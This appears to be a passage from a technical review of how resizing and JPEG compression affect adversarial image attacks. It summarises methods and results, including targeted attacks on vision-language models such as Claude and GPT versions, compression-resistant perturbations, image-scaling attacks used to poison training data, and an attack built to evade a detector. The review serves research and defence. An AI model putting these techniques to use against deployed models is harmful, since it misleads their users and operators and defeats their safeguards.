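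An attack can also vary resolution without knowing the victim's pipeline. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) changes a photograph so that vision-language models describe it as if it were a chosen target picture. The attack first imitates a coarse version of the target, reduced to 56 by 56 pixels and enlarged again, then a 112-pixel version, and finally the full 224-pixel version. This is meant to stop the perturbation from fitting fine details that matter only to the surrogates.

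In a test on 100 image pairs and five models, the full attack succeeded 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 77.6% without the coarse stages. The rate dropped by between 1 and 7 points on all five models, so the benefit is probably real but small. Removing the step that selects which of the surrogates' internal layers to imitate had a much larger effect, lowering the average to 62.8%. These tests vary the resolution of the target picture, not the victim's input size, so they provide little evidence about how well the attack works with an unfamiliar resizer.

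Success rates in the same paper also suggest how much results can vary for other reasons. With a budget of 16 grey levels and a different rule for success, the attack reached 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7, compared with at best 18.5% for Hu and colleagues on Claude 3.7. It reached 92.5% on GPT-4o but 60.8% on GPT-5.4. Wang, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that several factors may explain differences between versions. Hu and colleagues did not examine GPT-5.4, so a change in input pipeline could account for some of the 32-point difference between the two GPT versions.

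## JPEG compression

A hidden pipeline may also apply JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller by discarding detail that people hardly notice. Many adversarial perturbations consist largely of such detail, so compression can undo an attack without visibly changing the picture. The amount of detail removed depends mainly on the encoder's quality setting, a number up to 100.

### What each step does to a perturbation

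Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, set out the steps of JPEG and its standard tables. The encoder first converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel, Y, and two colour channels, Cb and Cr. If a perturbation changes red, green and blue by r, g and b grey levels, the new channels change by

ΔY = 0.299r + 0.587g + 0.114b

ΔCb = −0.169r − 0.331g + 0.5b

ΔCr = 0.5r − 0.419g − 0.081b

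The conversion from RGB to YCbCr loses almost no information, but it splits the perturbation between channels that JPEG treats very differently. If FGSM with a budget of 8 raises red and blue at a pixel and lowers green, the brightness changes by only 1.4 grey levels, while Cb and Cr change by 5.3 and 6.7.

Chroma subsampling then replaces each 2 × 2 square of colour values with its average. A checkerboard perturbation that shifts colour in opposite directions at adjacent pixels, without changing brightness, averages to zero. It disappears at every quality setting, including 100, unless the user has switched subsampling off.

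Next, the encoder cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT). This rewrites a block B as 64 coefficients, each giving the strength of one wave pattern:

C(u, v) = ¼ α(u) α(v) Σ B(x, y) cos((2x+1)uπ/16) cos((2y+1)vπ/16)

The sum runs over the 64 positions in the block, where α(0) is 1/√2 and every other α is 1. C(0, 0) measures the average brightness, and C(7, 7) measures the finest pattern. The transform is reversible. It is also linear, so the perturbation's coefficients add to those of the clean image.

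Most of the remaining loss comes from quantization. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size from a table and rounds the result to a whole number. The standard brightness table has small steps for coarse patterns and large steps for fine ones, ranging from 10 to 121 at quality 50. The encoder multiplies the table by 2 − q/50 for a quality q of 50 or more, and by 50/q for lower qualities.

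The decoder multiplies the whole numbers by the steps, reverses the transform, enlarges the colour channels and converts the image back to red, green and blue. It rounds the pixels to whole grey levels, and different decoders can give slightly different values.

### A checkerboard at quality 75

Take a flat grey block and add a brightness checkerboard that raises and lowers alternate pixels by a grey levels in all three channels. Its highest-frequency coefficient is

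C(7, 7) = ¼ · a · (5.126)² ≈ 6.6a

where 5.126 is the sum of the eight cosines in one direction after the alternating signs have made them all positive. At quality 75, the step for this coefficient is 99 × 0.5, which the encoder stores as 50. The clean block has nothing at this frequency, so the coefficient rounds to zero if 6.6a is less than 25, or a is less than about 3.8. The checkerboard's other coefficients are smaller and also round to zero until a reaches about 10.

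A checkerboard of 3 grey levels therefore vanishes, but one of 4 gives a coefficient of 26, which rounds up to a full step of 50. After decoding, the pattern is about 12 grey levels strong in the middle of the block and 0.5 at the corners, so compression has pushed the perturbation past a budget of 4. Any checkerboard between 3.8 and about 10 grey levels gives the same decoded pattern.

Coarse patterns survive JPEG compression much more easily than fine ones. Brightening a whole block by *a* grey levels adds 8*a* to its lowest-frequency coefficient, whose step at quality 75 is 8. The table shows the size below which each pattern disappears if the clean coefficient is a whole multiple of the step, including zero.

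| Quality | Lowest-frequency step | Uniform brightening disappears below | Highest-frequency step | Checkerboard disappears below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 | 2 grey levels | 198 | 15 grey levels |
| 50 | 16 | 1 | 99 | 7.5 |
| 75 | 8 | 0.5 | 50 | 3.8 |
| 90 | 3 | 0.2 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.08 |

These thresholds vary with the texture of the clean image. If the block's highest-frequency coefficient is already 20, a checkerboard of 1 grey level raises it to 26.6, so it rounds to 50 instead of 0.

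### Who compresses the image

A researcher can accidentally compress adversarial images by saving them as JPEG files. As with rounding, if only the victim receives the saved files, part of the gap between surrogate and victim comes from the file format. Saving the images in a lossless format such as PNG avoids this.

Social networks usually recompress uploaded images. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)*, a 2023 paper, describes JPEG compression as nearly universal among them. Tests of attacks through these platforms should include this compression, whose quality the attacker can't choose.

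A defender may also compress and decompress every image on purpose before classifying it. As with random resizing, tests against an attacker who doesn't know about this step can overstate the protection.

It also matters whether images are compressed before or after the attack. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) perturbs images after compressing them, so JPEG does not alter the perturbation. The paper argues that compression makes the network easier to attack in this case. It describes the perturbation budgets as identical across settings, but its default FGSM budget is 0.01 for ordinary images and 0.02 for compressed ones, which would favour that conclusion if the experiments used these defaults.

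### The destruction rate

The destruction rate of Kurakin and colleagues is the share of successful adversarial images that the network labels correctly again after a transformation T, such as JPEG compression. For a set of images x with adversarial versions x′, it is

d = Σ C(x) · (1 − C(x′)) · C(T(x′)) / Σ C(x) · (1 − C(x′))

Here C is 1 if the network labels the image correctly and 0 if it doesn't.

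They measured this rate for Inception-v3 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16 grey levels. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the FGSM and iterative FGSM images. Blur, noise and JPEG destroyed more, up to 80% or 90% for iterative attacks, but none destroyed every adversarial image. FGSM was the most robust attack, and an iterative attack that targets the least likely class was the most fragile.

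The same order appears in their tests with printed and photographed images, where the destruction rates at a budget of 16 were 12.5% for FGSM, 40.4% for iterative FGSM and 72.2% for the least-likely-class attack. For FGSM, the pipeline loss was close to zero despite the 12.5% destruction rate. The network's accuracy on the FGSM images was 36.3% before photographing and 36.4% afterwards, because photographing corrected some labels and made about as many others wrong.

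### How much compression undoes

In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) used FGSM to attack OverFeat, an early ImageNet network with 58% accuracy on clean images. They kept the JPEG quality at 75 and varied the perturbation budget.

| Budget in grey levels | Accuracy without JPEG | Accuracy after JPEG | Share of lost accuracy recovered |
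|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 16% |

The pipeline loss is 25 points at a budget of 1 but only 8 points at a budget of 10. This fits the checkerboard example, where JPEG compression at quality 75 removes the pattern if it is weaker than 3.8 grey levels, although real perturbations mix many patterns.

Dziugaite and colleagues also checked whether any disturbance of the same size would help. They took the changes that JPEG made to each adversarial image with a budget of 1, shuffled them among the pixels and added them to the adversarial image. Accuracy fell from 23% to 7%, so JPEG's benefit depends on which patterns it removes.

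*Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2017) varied JPEG quality for small networks trained on CIFAR-10 or German traffic signs. Stronger compression at first made FGSM and DeepFool less successful, but their success rates rose again at low qualities, probably because the compression itself began to cause misclassifications. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's success rate fell most steeply between no compression and quality 100, where quantization removes almost nothing. Das and colleagues suggest that DeepFool mainly attacks the colour channels, which JPEG subsamples even at quality 100.

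Rounding to whole pixel values is another possible cause, since rounding alone undid most of DeepFool's successes in tests by Bu and colleagues. Saving the same images as PNG files would have distinguished between the two explanations.

Das and colleagues also retrained their networks on compressed images and combined the votes of nine of them on nine compressed versions of each picture. This raised accuracy on DeepFool images from 27.4% to 82.7% on CIFAR-10, close to their accuracy on clean images. Because retraining changes the networks' weights as well as the pipeline, the gain doesn't measure how much of the attack is lost in the pipeline.

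Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018), in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, fixed the amount of distortion instead of the quality setting. They compressed each adversarial image until it reached a chosen peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) relative to the uncompressed version. PSNR is measured in decibels and falls as distortion grows. The table shows Inception-v3's accuracy in percent on 1,000 images at each PSNR, along with the equivalent typical pixel change.

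| Compression | FGSM, budget 5 | FGSM, budget 10 | FGSM, budget 20 | Iterative FGSM, budget 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1 | 24.4 | 26.6 | 1.6 |
| 31 dB (7 grey levels) | 36.9 | 26.0 | 28.3 | 3.1 |
| 28 dB (10 grey levels) | 50.2 | 31.9 | 28.3 | 22.9 |
| 25 dB (14 grey levels) | 49.9 | 45.7 | 31.7 | 45.2 |
| 23 dB (18 grey levels) | 37.9 | 41.5 | 36.1 | 39.3 |

Larger perturbations require more distortion before accuracy recovers. Iterative FGSM is far stronger than FGSM before compression, but at 25 dB it is weaker than FGSM with a budget of 20. Compressing the images can therefore change how attacks rank. When Aydemir and colleagues compressed the files as far as their tools allowed, JPEG2000, a later format that doesn't use separate blocks, restored more accuracy than JPEG. Accuracy on the images with a budget of 5 reached 63.4% with JPEG2000 and 47.5% with JPEG.

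Stronger compression eventually removes features needed for classification. In *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) chose the JPEG level that gave the best accuracy against several attacks on ResNet-50, but reached only 52% on 300 images. Compressing the background more strongly than the main object raised this to 82%.

Images that pass through several services may be JPEG-compressed more than once. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) tested repeated compression against iterative FGSM on ImageNet. At quality 95, accuracy on adversarial images was still improving after 50 rounds. At quality 10, it levelled off sooner but at a lower value. Accuracy on clean images depended mainly on the quality setting and changed little with the number of rounds, so repeated mild compression may weaken an attack without causing many more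 errors on clean images.

### Transfer before and after JPEG

Most of these experiments measure how much the preprocessing pipeline weakens an attack on the surrogate, not on a different victim model. Recent measurements of transfer before and after JPEG compression at a stated quality seem rare.

The closest 2026 figures come from Wang, Ma and colleagues, who tested six targeted attacks on vision-language models with 1,000 image pairs. They don't state the JPEG quality they used, but for this defence they cite Dziugaite and colleagues, who used quality 75. The table shows success rates (%) before and after compression, including those for PRAF-Attack, Wang, Ma and colleagues' own method.

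| Attack | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | LLaVA-1.6 13B | InternVL3.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiffVLM | 21.8 → 17.1 | 23.1 → 18.7 | 30.9 → 26.8 | 26.1 → 20.6 |
| M-Attack | 53.8 → 31.0 | 59.4 → 35.2 | 66.6 → 55.5 | 63.1 → 41.3 |
| FOA | 56.8 → 33.3 | 63.4 → 40.0 | 71.7 → 60.3 | 65.9 → 45.0 |
| M-Attack-v2 | 72.3 → 46.9 | 78.7 → 57.2 | 81.7 → 70.0 | 77.6 → 58.6 |
| MPCAttack | 76.5 → 54.8 | 83.7 → 68.1 | 83.1 → 77.0 | 83.9 → 71.4 |
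| PRAF-Attack | 86.0 → 58.5 | 90.2 → 68.1 | 88.6 → 81.2 | 89.5 → 72.5 |

JPEG compression lowered attack success by 5 to 20 points, averaged over the four models. The attacks' average ranking stayed the same, but PRAF-Attack's lead over MPCAttack shrank from 6.8 points to 2.3.

JPEG changed the comparison between victims much more. PRAF-Attack's results on LLaVA and Qwen differed by 2.6 points without JPEG and by 22.7 points with it. A study of this attack could therefore find LLaVA far more vulnerable than Qwen or about equally vulnerable, depending on whether it compressed the images. JPEG weakened all six attacks least on LLaVA, perhaps because LLaVA's image encoder belongs to the same family as several of the surrogates and the attacks fool it by a wider margin.

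Ordinary errors affect these figures less than they affect the classifier results, because success requires a match with the target picture. One weak attack in the same study succeeded on only 0.1% to 0.3% of uncompressed images, so the baseline success rate is close to zero.

A success rate for compressed images alone doesn't show how much JPEG compression weakened an attack. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025), for example, reports 65.4% success against JPEG for an attack made on ResNet-50 with CIFAR-10 images. Without the success rate for the same images uncompressed, that figure could reflect a large loss or none.

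*DRIFT* (2026) states the JPEG qualities it tested, but it attacks robot controllers with an adversarial patch, which strongly changes a small area of the image. At qualities of 75 and above, the patch still succeeded 75% to 100% of the time on two of the four groups of tasks. At 50 and below, its success rate fell to between 0% and 12% on three of the four. The quality at which compression stops a classifier attack with a small perturbation budget could be quite different.

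### Computing gradients through JPEG

An attacker who expects compression can include it in the attack, so that the gradient shows which changes will survive. Quantization makes this difficult because a rounded value stays constant until it jumps to the next whole number, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide the attack.

Shin and Song replace rounding with a smooth approximation during the attack:

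round(z) + (z − round(z))³

The cubic approximation to rounding differs from true rounding by at most 0.125. Its slope is 3(z − round(z))², which is zero at whole numbers and 0.75 halfway between them. At quality 75, a checkerboard of 1 grey level in a flat block gives z = 0.13 and a slope of 0.05. The attack therefore gives little weight to a change that compression would remove, and more to coefficients close to a rounding threshold or with small quantization steps.

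Later work approximates rounding in other ways. The 2023 paper on social networks compares a polynomial with a Fourier approximation whose accuracy the user can adjust. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which aims to stop people from using someone's photos to train a deepfake generator, applies exact rounding when it computes the image. When it computes the gradient, it treats rounding as leaving the value unchanged, so the attack uses the true compressed image but only an approximate gradient.

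The approximation has to be reasonably faithful. *Clipping free attacks against artificial neural networks* (2018) modelled JPEG as a filter that removes high frequencies and found that this didn't produce strong attacks. Such a filter omits the rounding thresholds that determine which of the remaining changes survive.

### When the quality differs from the one assumed

Shin and Song attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and tested the resulting images without JPEG and at JPEG qualities 75, 50 and 25. The table shows the percentage of images for which iterative FGSM produced the class the attacker had chosen. In the rows marked "all four", the attack combined the gradients for all four cases.

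| Budget | Attacker prepared for | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | No JPEG | 99.2 | 9.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 7 | Quality 25 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 14.2 | 64.5 |
| 7 | All four | 97.2 | 90.5 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
| 9 | No JPEG | 98.3 | 25.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 9 | Quality 75 | 72.3 | 94.6 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| 9 | All four | 98.5 | 96.3 | 93.4 | 82.9 |

Making adversarial images for one JPEG quality gives them little protection against stronger compression. Those made for quality 25 also fail without JPEG, so they depend on the compression to work. Making images for all four cases solves most of the problem and, with a budget of 9, doesn't lower the success rate on uncompressed images. Shin and Song describe their best improvement as 691-fold, but this is a rise from only 0.1% to 69.1%.

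JPEG compression reduces attack success much less when any wrong class counts as success. With a budget of only 3, iterative FGSM without preparation fooled the network on 99.8% of uncompressed images, 90.5% at JPEG quality 75, 69.6% at quality 50 and 55.8% at quality 25. The 55.8% includes many ordinary errors, because the network also misclassified 39.8% of clean images at quality 25, up from 29.3% without JPEG.

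These results contradict a claim in *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) that an adversarial image made for quality 50 will fail at quality 75. In Shin and Song's test with a budget of 3, images made for quality 50 lowered accuracy at quality 75 to 6.5%, compared with 66.3% on clean images. The same images were much less effective at quality 25, where accuracy was 45.9%. An attack's success at a different quality seems to depend on both the direction of the mismatch and the attacker's goal.

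An attacker who doesn't know the JPEG quality can also vary it during training. *TAFIM* (2021), a method for protecting photos of faces against manipulation, draws a random quality from 1 to 99 at each training step, because training at one fixed quality worked less well at other qualities. *Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing* (2024) makes the perturbation smoother, so that JPEG has less fine detail to remove and the attacker doesn't have to choose a quality.

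An attacker who knows the exact JPEG quality may still not recover all of the success rate lost to compression. At quality 50, *DRIFT* raised its success rate from 2% to 28.7% by including JPEG in the attack, but this was still well below its rate without compression.

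## Perturbations that survive preprocessing or depend on it

Resizing DeepFool images by one pixel stops nearly all of them from fooling the model, while some other attacks keep most of their success rate after heavy JPEG compression. Three properties of the perturbation account for much of the difference: how large it is relative to the smallest change the pipeline preserves, how fine its pattern is, and how far it moves the image past the decision boundary.

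### What decides survival

A linear approximation shows how the three properties fit together. Let m be the network's score for its best wrong label minus its score for the true one, so the attack succeeds when m is positive. Let g be the gradient of m, d the perturbation, and d′ what remains of it after preprocessing. If the network is roughly linear near the image, preprocessing lowers m by g · (d − d′), and the attack survives if

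m > g · (d − d′)

The left side is the margin, and the right side is what the pipeline removes, which depends on the perturbation's size and pattern. The formula leaves out the pipeline's effect on the clean image, which can also raise or lower m.

Perturbation size matters most for rounding and JPEG, because both can erase a change that is small relative to their quantization steps. Resizing has no such threshold and removes the same share of a given pattern whether the budget is 2 or 16, so a larger budget helps only by giving the attack more margin.

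Interpolation and JPEG both weaken fine patterns more than coarse ones, so a perturbation's frequency affects how well it survives them. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) showed that changing only the low-frequency part of an image is enough to fool a classifier. This restriction also leaves the attack fewer values to search through, which might be why it works. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) tested this by confining perturbations to chosen groups of DCT coefficients. Perturbations confined to other frequencies generally did worse, so the smaller search does not explain the advantage.

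The same experiments found a significant advantage only on defended models. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAA*, also report that low-frequency perturbations transfer especially well to adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training changes a network's weights but not its input pipeline, so this part of the advantage does not come from surviving preprocessing. A low-frequency perturbation that transfers well to a defended model may do so because it survives preprocessing better or because it suits that network better.

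An attack can fail even when the pipeline leaves its perturbation intact, so low frequency alone cannot explain which attacks survive. For example, Xie and colleagues' brightness changes undid most DeepFool attacks on Inception-v3 while leaving the perturbation largely intact. These attacks failed because they had too little margin. DeepFool lengthens its perturbation by 2% to cross the boundary, so in the linear approximation a 2% loss is enough to undo the attack. An attack that pushes twice as far as necessary can lose half its effect and still succeed.

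Bu and colleagues' tests of the Carlini-Wagner attack support this, since a higher confidence setting made its adversarial examples far more likely to survive rounding. But that setting also made the perturbations larger, so more of their pixel changes probably exceeded half a grey level, and the tests cannot separate this effect from that of the larger margin. Transfer depends on the margin on the victim model, which the attacker cannot measure without access to that model.

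### Input diversity and translation-invariant attacks

Input diversity takes the random resizing and padding that Xie and colleagues proposed as a defence and puts it inside the attack. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* adds it to iterative FGSM. Each step works as follows:

1. With probability p, resize the current adversarial image to a random size and place it at a random position in a frame of zeros. Otherwise, leave it unchanged.
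2. Feed the result to the surrogate and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the untransformed image.
3. Move every pixel by the step size in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip the image to the budget.

In symbols, with T for the random transformation and α for the step size,

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(T(xₜ), y)) )

When the transformation probability p is 0, the attack is ordinary iterative FGSM. When p is 1, every input to the surrogate is transformed, which tends to raise the attack's success on other networks and lower it on the surrogate. In the paper's tests, resizing with padding transferred better than rotation or flipping.

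The gradient passes back through the resizer. If R is the resizing map and g is the gradient at the resized pixels, the gradient at the original pixels is Rᵀg. Each original pixel gets a weighted sum of the gradients at the resized pixels it contributed to, which partly averages out fine variation. The size and position change from step to step, so patterns that work at only one alignment tend to cancel and those that work at many build up.

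*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) optimizes the perturbation over many shifted copies of the image. Computing a gradient for every copy would be slow, so the attack computes one gradient per step and blurs it with a fixed kernel. This equals a weighted average of the copies' gradients if shifting the image only shifts the gradient. Combined with input diversity and computed on four ordinary networks, the attack fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average. The blur also removes fine patterns, so the perturbation should withstand resizing better.

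### Better transfer or a tolerated resizer

Either attack may raise the measured transfer rate because its perturbations work on more networks or because they survive the victim's resizer. The two contributions add up:

gain in a normal test = gain in a matched test + reduction in pipeline loss

Suppose a plain attack fools a victim on 45% of images in a matched test and 30% through the normal pipeline, and input diversity raises these figures to 55% and 48%. The gain through the normal pipeline is 18 points. Ten of those points come from better transfer between the networks, and the other eight come from the pipeline reducing the success rate by only 7 points instead of 15.

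There is evidence for both contributions. The original tests of input diversity used 299-pixel images for every network, so the victims did not resize them and tolerance to resizing cannot explain the gains. In *S4ST*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) found that simple scaling inside the attack improved targeted transfer more than any other basic transformation they tried. They attribute this to most vision models being trained on randomly resized crops, which makes them all somewhat insensitive to scale. In *MAA*, Zhang, Bai and Huang (2025) attack vision-language models by enlarging and cropping images, and similarly attribute the attack's success to features that do not depend on one model.

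*Defense-guided Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2020) argues that the input-diversity attack benefits from the corresponding defence, resizing and padding. These transformations weaken a finished perturbation, so the attacker can optimize the perturbation to withstand them. In the 2017 tests of that defence, attacks that accounted for many resizing patterns succeeded more often against a single defended network. The network's weights were the same throughout, so none of this gain came from transfer between models.

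### The Scissors Effect

Input diversity does not help every surrogate. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. The attack was iterative FGSM with momentum, run for ten steps of 2 grey levels within a budget of 16, once without input diversity and once with it at every step. The victims were two convolutional networks, Inception-v3 and ConvNeXt-B, and two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 ImageNet images that each victim misclassified without and with input diversity.

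| Surrogate | Average | Inception-v3 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.0 → 58.6 | 51.9 → 66.5 | 34.9 → 49.2 | 40.9 → 54.1 | 48.3 → 64.6 |
| Adversarially trained | 76.0 → 65.7 | 86.0 → 80.9 | 82.3 → 75.5 | 68.6 → 55.5 | 66.9 → 50.7 |

The two success rates diverge like scissor blades when plotted against p, which gives the effect its name. The adversarially trained network remains the better surrogate even with input diversity, but testing a defence with this combination makes the defence look stronger than it is.

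These rates include the victims' ordinary errors. When Jiang and Chen counted only images whose clean versions the victim classified correctly, the ordinary surrogate's average without input diversity was about 31% instead of 44%. The effects of input diversity grew to +18.0 and −12.1 points.

They also varied the strength of adversarial training while keeping the architecture and training method fixed. The next table shows transfer to Swin-B on 500 images. The first column is the perturbation budget used to train the surrogate.

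| Training budget in grey levels | Without input diversity | With input diversity | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 41.2% | 54.2% | +13.0 |
| 0.5 | 88.4% | 82.9% | −5.5 |
| 1 | 86.0% | 79.1% | −6.9 |
| 2 | 78.4% | 65.9% | −12.5 |
| 4 | 62.2% | 51.3% | −10.9 |
| 8 | 44.4% | 37.8% | −6.6 |

Even very mild adversarial training reversed the effect on this victim. On ViT-B/16, the change was close to zero at training budgets of 0.5 and 1, and clearly negative only at budgets of 2 or more.

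The effect went in the same direction for most other attacks. Jiang and Chen added input diversity to ten attacks and tested them on Swin-B. It lowered the success rates of all ten when the surrogate was adversarially trained and raised those of nine when the surrogate was ordinary. Many of the changes were small, and only four with each surrogate were clearly distinguishable from chance.

To find out which part of input diversity is responsible, they applied resizing and shifting separately, using a version that enlarges the image. On adversarially trained surrogates, resizing lowered success by 9.7 points and shifting lowered it by 2.3. On ordinary surrogates, resizing added 4.4 points and shifting added 8.5. Shifting moves pixels without blending them, so about two thirds of the benefit on ordinary surrogates did not depend on interpolation. Interpolation seems to affect the drop on adversarially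 trained surrogates, which was roughly half as large with bicubic resizing, which blurs less.

#### The proposed mechanism

Jiang and Chen attribute the reversal to how noisy the surrogate's gradient is. On an ordinary network, the gradient changes direction when the image changes by as little as one grey level. Averaging over resized copies removes some of this noise but also distorts the underlying direction. An adversarially trained network has a steadier gradient, so averaging removes little noise and still distorts the direction.

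They make this precise with a simplified model in which the gradient is a useful signal plus random noise. Let ρ be the squared strength of the signal divided by that of the noise. The alignment between the attack's direction and the useful one is then

without input diversity: √( ρ / (1 + ρ) )

with input diversity: c / √( 1 + k/ρ )

Here c is the cosine of the angle by which resizing turns the signal, and k measures how much noise remains, relative to the signal, after resizing and averaging. In their measurements, ρ was 1.0 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 37 for the adversarially trained one. With illustrative values of 0.95 for c and 0.05 for k, input diversity would raise the alignment from 0.71 to 0.93 on the ordinary network and lower it from 0.99 to 0.95 on the adversarially trained one.

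Direct measurements on 15 surrogates partly support the explanation. Averaging over 20 random transformations reduced the noise on all six ordinary networks but increased it on eight of the nine adversarially trained ones, because the transformations add their own randomness. The averaging shifted the gradient by a similar amount in both groups.

Input diversity raised transfer from the ordinary ViT-B/16 by about 13 points but lowered it from one adversarially trained network, even though the two networks' gradients contained similar amounts of fine detail (scores of 0.37 and 0.35, respectively). The simpler explanation, that adversarially trained networks have coarser gradients, therefore fits less well.

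#### Limits of the result

Jiang and Chen treat the reversal as established but the mechanism as only a candidate. Real gradients did not follow the linear model, and a threshold computed from a version of it predicted the direction of the effect on only two of seven new surrogates. The network trained with a budget of 8 is also an exception, because its gradient is as noisy as an ordinary network's and input diversity should have helped, but success fell by 6.6 points.

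A cruder rule did better. It measures how consistent the gradient's direction stays when the image changes slightly, and turns input diversity off when that consistency exceeds a set threshold. Jiang and Chen fixed the rule in advance, and it correctly predicted whether input diversity would help or hurt on all seven new ImageNet surrogates, although one effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Over 27 combinations of model and dataset, however, it was right 21 times, no more often than checking whether the surrogate had been adversarially trained.

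The effect is also several times smaller on 32-pixel images. On CIFAR-100, which has images of this size, input diversity changed success by at most 1.5 points at the default setting, and the reversal disappeared. The experiments cover only networks trained against attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel, and they don't include attacks that combine several surrogates.

Jiang and Chen varied resizing inside the attack but did not vary the victim's resizer, so their results cannot show how much input diversity reduces pipeline loss. They do show that tolerance of the resizer is not enough to improve the attack, since the same four victims became harder to fool when the surrogate was adversarially trained. The attack may still have become more tolerant, but greater harm to the gradient could have hidden that gain.

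The paper also shows, unintentionally, that measured transfer can depend on the attack library. For the adversarially trained surrogate and Swin-B, nominally the same momentum attack succeeded on 68.6% of images with one library and 42.2% with another. This 26-point gap is more than twice the average harm from input diversity. The libraries differ in preprocessing, step size and default number of steps, so the share of the gap due to preprocessing is unknown.

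### Image-scaling attacks

Preprocessing can also create an attack's success. In an image-scaling attack, the full-size file looks like one picture and turns into another when the victim shrinks it. Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, write the task as follows. Given a source picture S and a target picture T at the network's input size, find the change Δ that

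minimizes ‖Δ‖² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

while keeping every pixel between 0 and 255. Here ε is not a perturbation budget. It limits how far the shrunken image may differ from T, and individual pixels of the large image may change by any amount.

The attack works because many resizers skip most of the original pixels. When plain bilinear interpolation shrinks a 672-pixel image to 224 pixels, it uses only the centre of each 3 × 3 block. An attacker can replace those centres with the pixels of T, which changes one pixel in nine, and the network then receives T exactly. If the victim averages each block instead, eight ninths of every new pixel come from S and one ninth from T, so the network receives a slightly tinted version of S.

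Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, note that the attacker needs to know only the scaling algorithm and the input size, not the network or its training data. Both have few likely values, and an attacker can work them out by querying the system. The changed pixels are evenly spaced, which produces peaks at predictable places in the image's frequency spectrum. By looking for these peaks, Quiring and colleagues detected every attack that replaced the whole picture, though an attacker who knew of this test could evade it.

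Image-scaling attacks can also help attackers poison training data. Quiring and Rieck trained a small network to give a chosen label whenever a black square appeared in the corner of the image. Hiding the square with a scaling attack did not lower the success rate, although the square was then easy for a person to miss in the full-size file.

### Why a shared resizer can imitate transfer

A network that labels an image-scaling attack as T is correct, because the resized image it receives is a picture of T. If ten accurate networks use the same resizer, they will all label such a file T, and an experimenter who compares their answers with the label of S will record a transfer rate near 100% for every pair. Switching to area averaging could bring the rate close to zero without changing any weights. Neither rate is evidence about whether the networks share weaknesses.

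Ordinary attacks can produce a milder version of this error. When FGSM perturbs a large photograph through a plain bilinear resizer, victim models with the same resizer receive the perturbation at full strength, but a resizer with anti-aliasing would remove most of it. High success across many architectures then shows that the perturbation works on those networks behind that resizer. Testing more networks with the same resizer does not show whether the perturbation would survive a different pipeline.

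### Images that become adversarial only after preprocessing

CAA, the attack by Zou and colleagues, produces images that most classifiers label correctly until scaling or JPEG compression turns them into adversarial examples. Unlike in an image-scaling attack, the picture looks the same before and after this processing. CAA is designed to evade a detector that inspects the file before the victim's pipeline processes it.

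The method combines a mostly coarse perturbation that fools the network with a mostly fine one that hides the effect. Preprocessing removes much of the fine perturbation and leaves the coarse one to act. The attack constructs them in two stages:

- A generator network learns to produce the coarse perturbation. During training, the image passes through random scaling to between 400 and 500 pixels and JPEG compression at qualities from 20 to 80, and the perturbation must fool the surrogate afterwards.
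- An iterative attack then adds the fine perturbation in 100 steps. It makes the surrogate's internal features resemble those of the clean image before preprocessing and those of the first-stage adversarial image afterwards.

Zou and colleagues tested 448-pixel images with a total perturbation budget of 16 grey levels. Before preprocessing, the attack succeeded on adversarially trained networks for about 16% of the images on average. After preprocessing, average attack success on defended networks was 96.3%. The two sets of networks were not identical, but the pipeline loss is clearly negative, at roughly −80 points.

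The second stage creates this dependence on preprocessing without making the attack stronger. With the first stage alone, success after preprocessing averaged 92.8%, and only 7.2% of images were classified correctly before preprocessing. Adding ten steps of the second stage raised correct classification before preprocessing to 37.2% and slightly lowered success afterward, to 91.6%. The coarse perturbation therefore fools many networks with or without a resizer, and the fine perturbation masks this effect until preprocessing removes the fine perturbation. Success also changed little when Zou and colleagues used other interpolation rules and forms of JPEG, so CAA, unlike an image-scaling attack, does not exploit one particular resizer.

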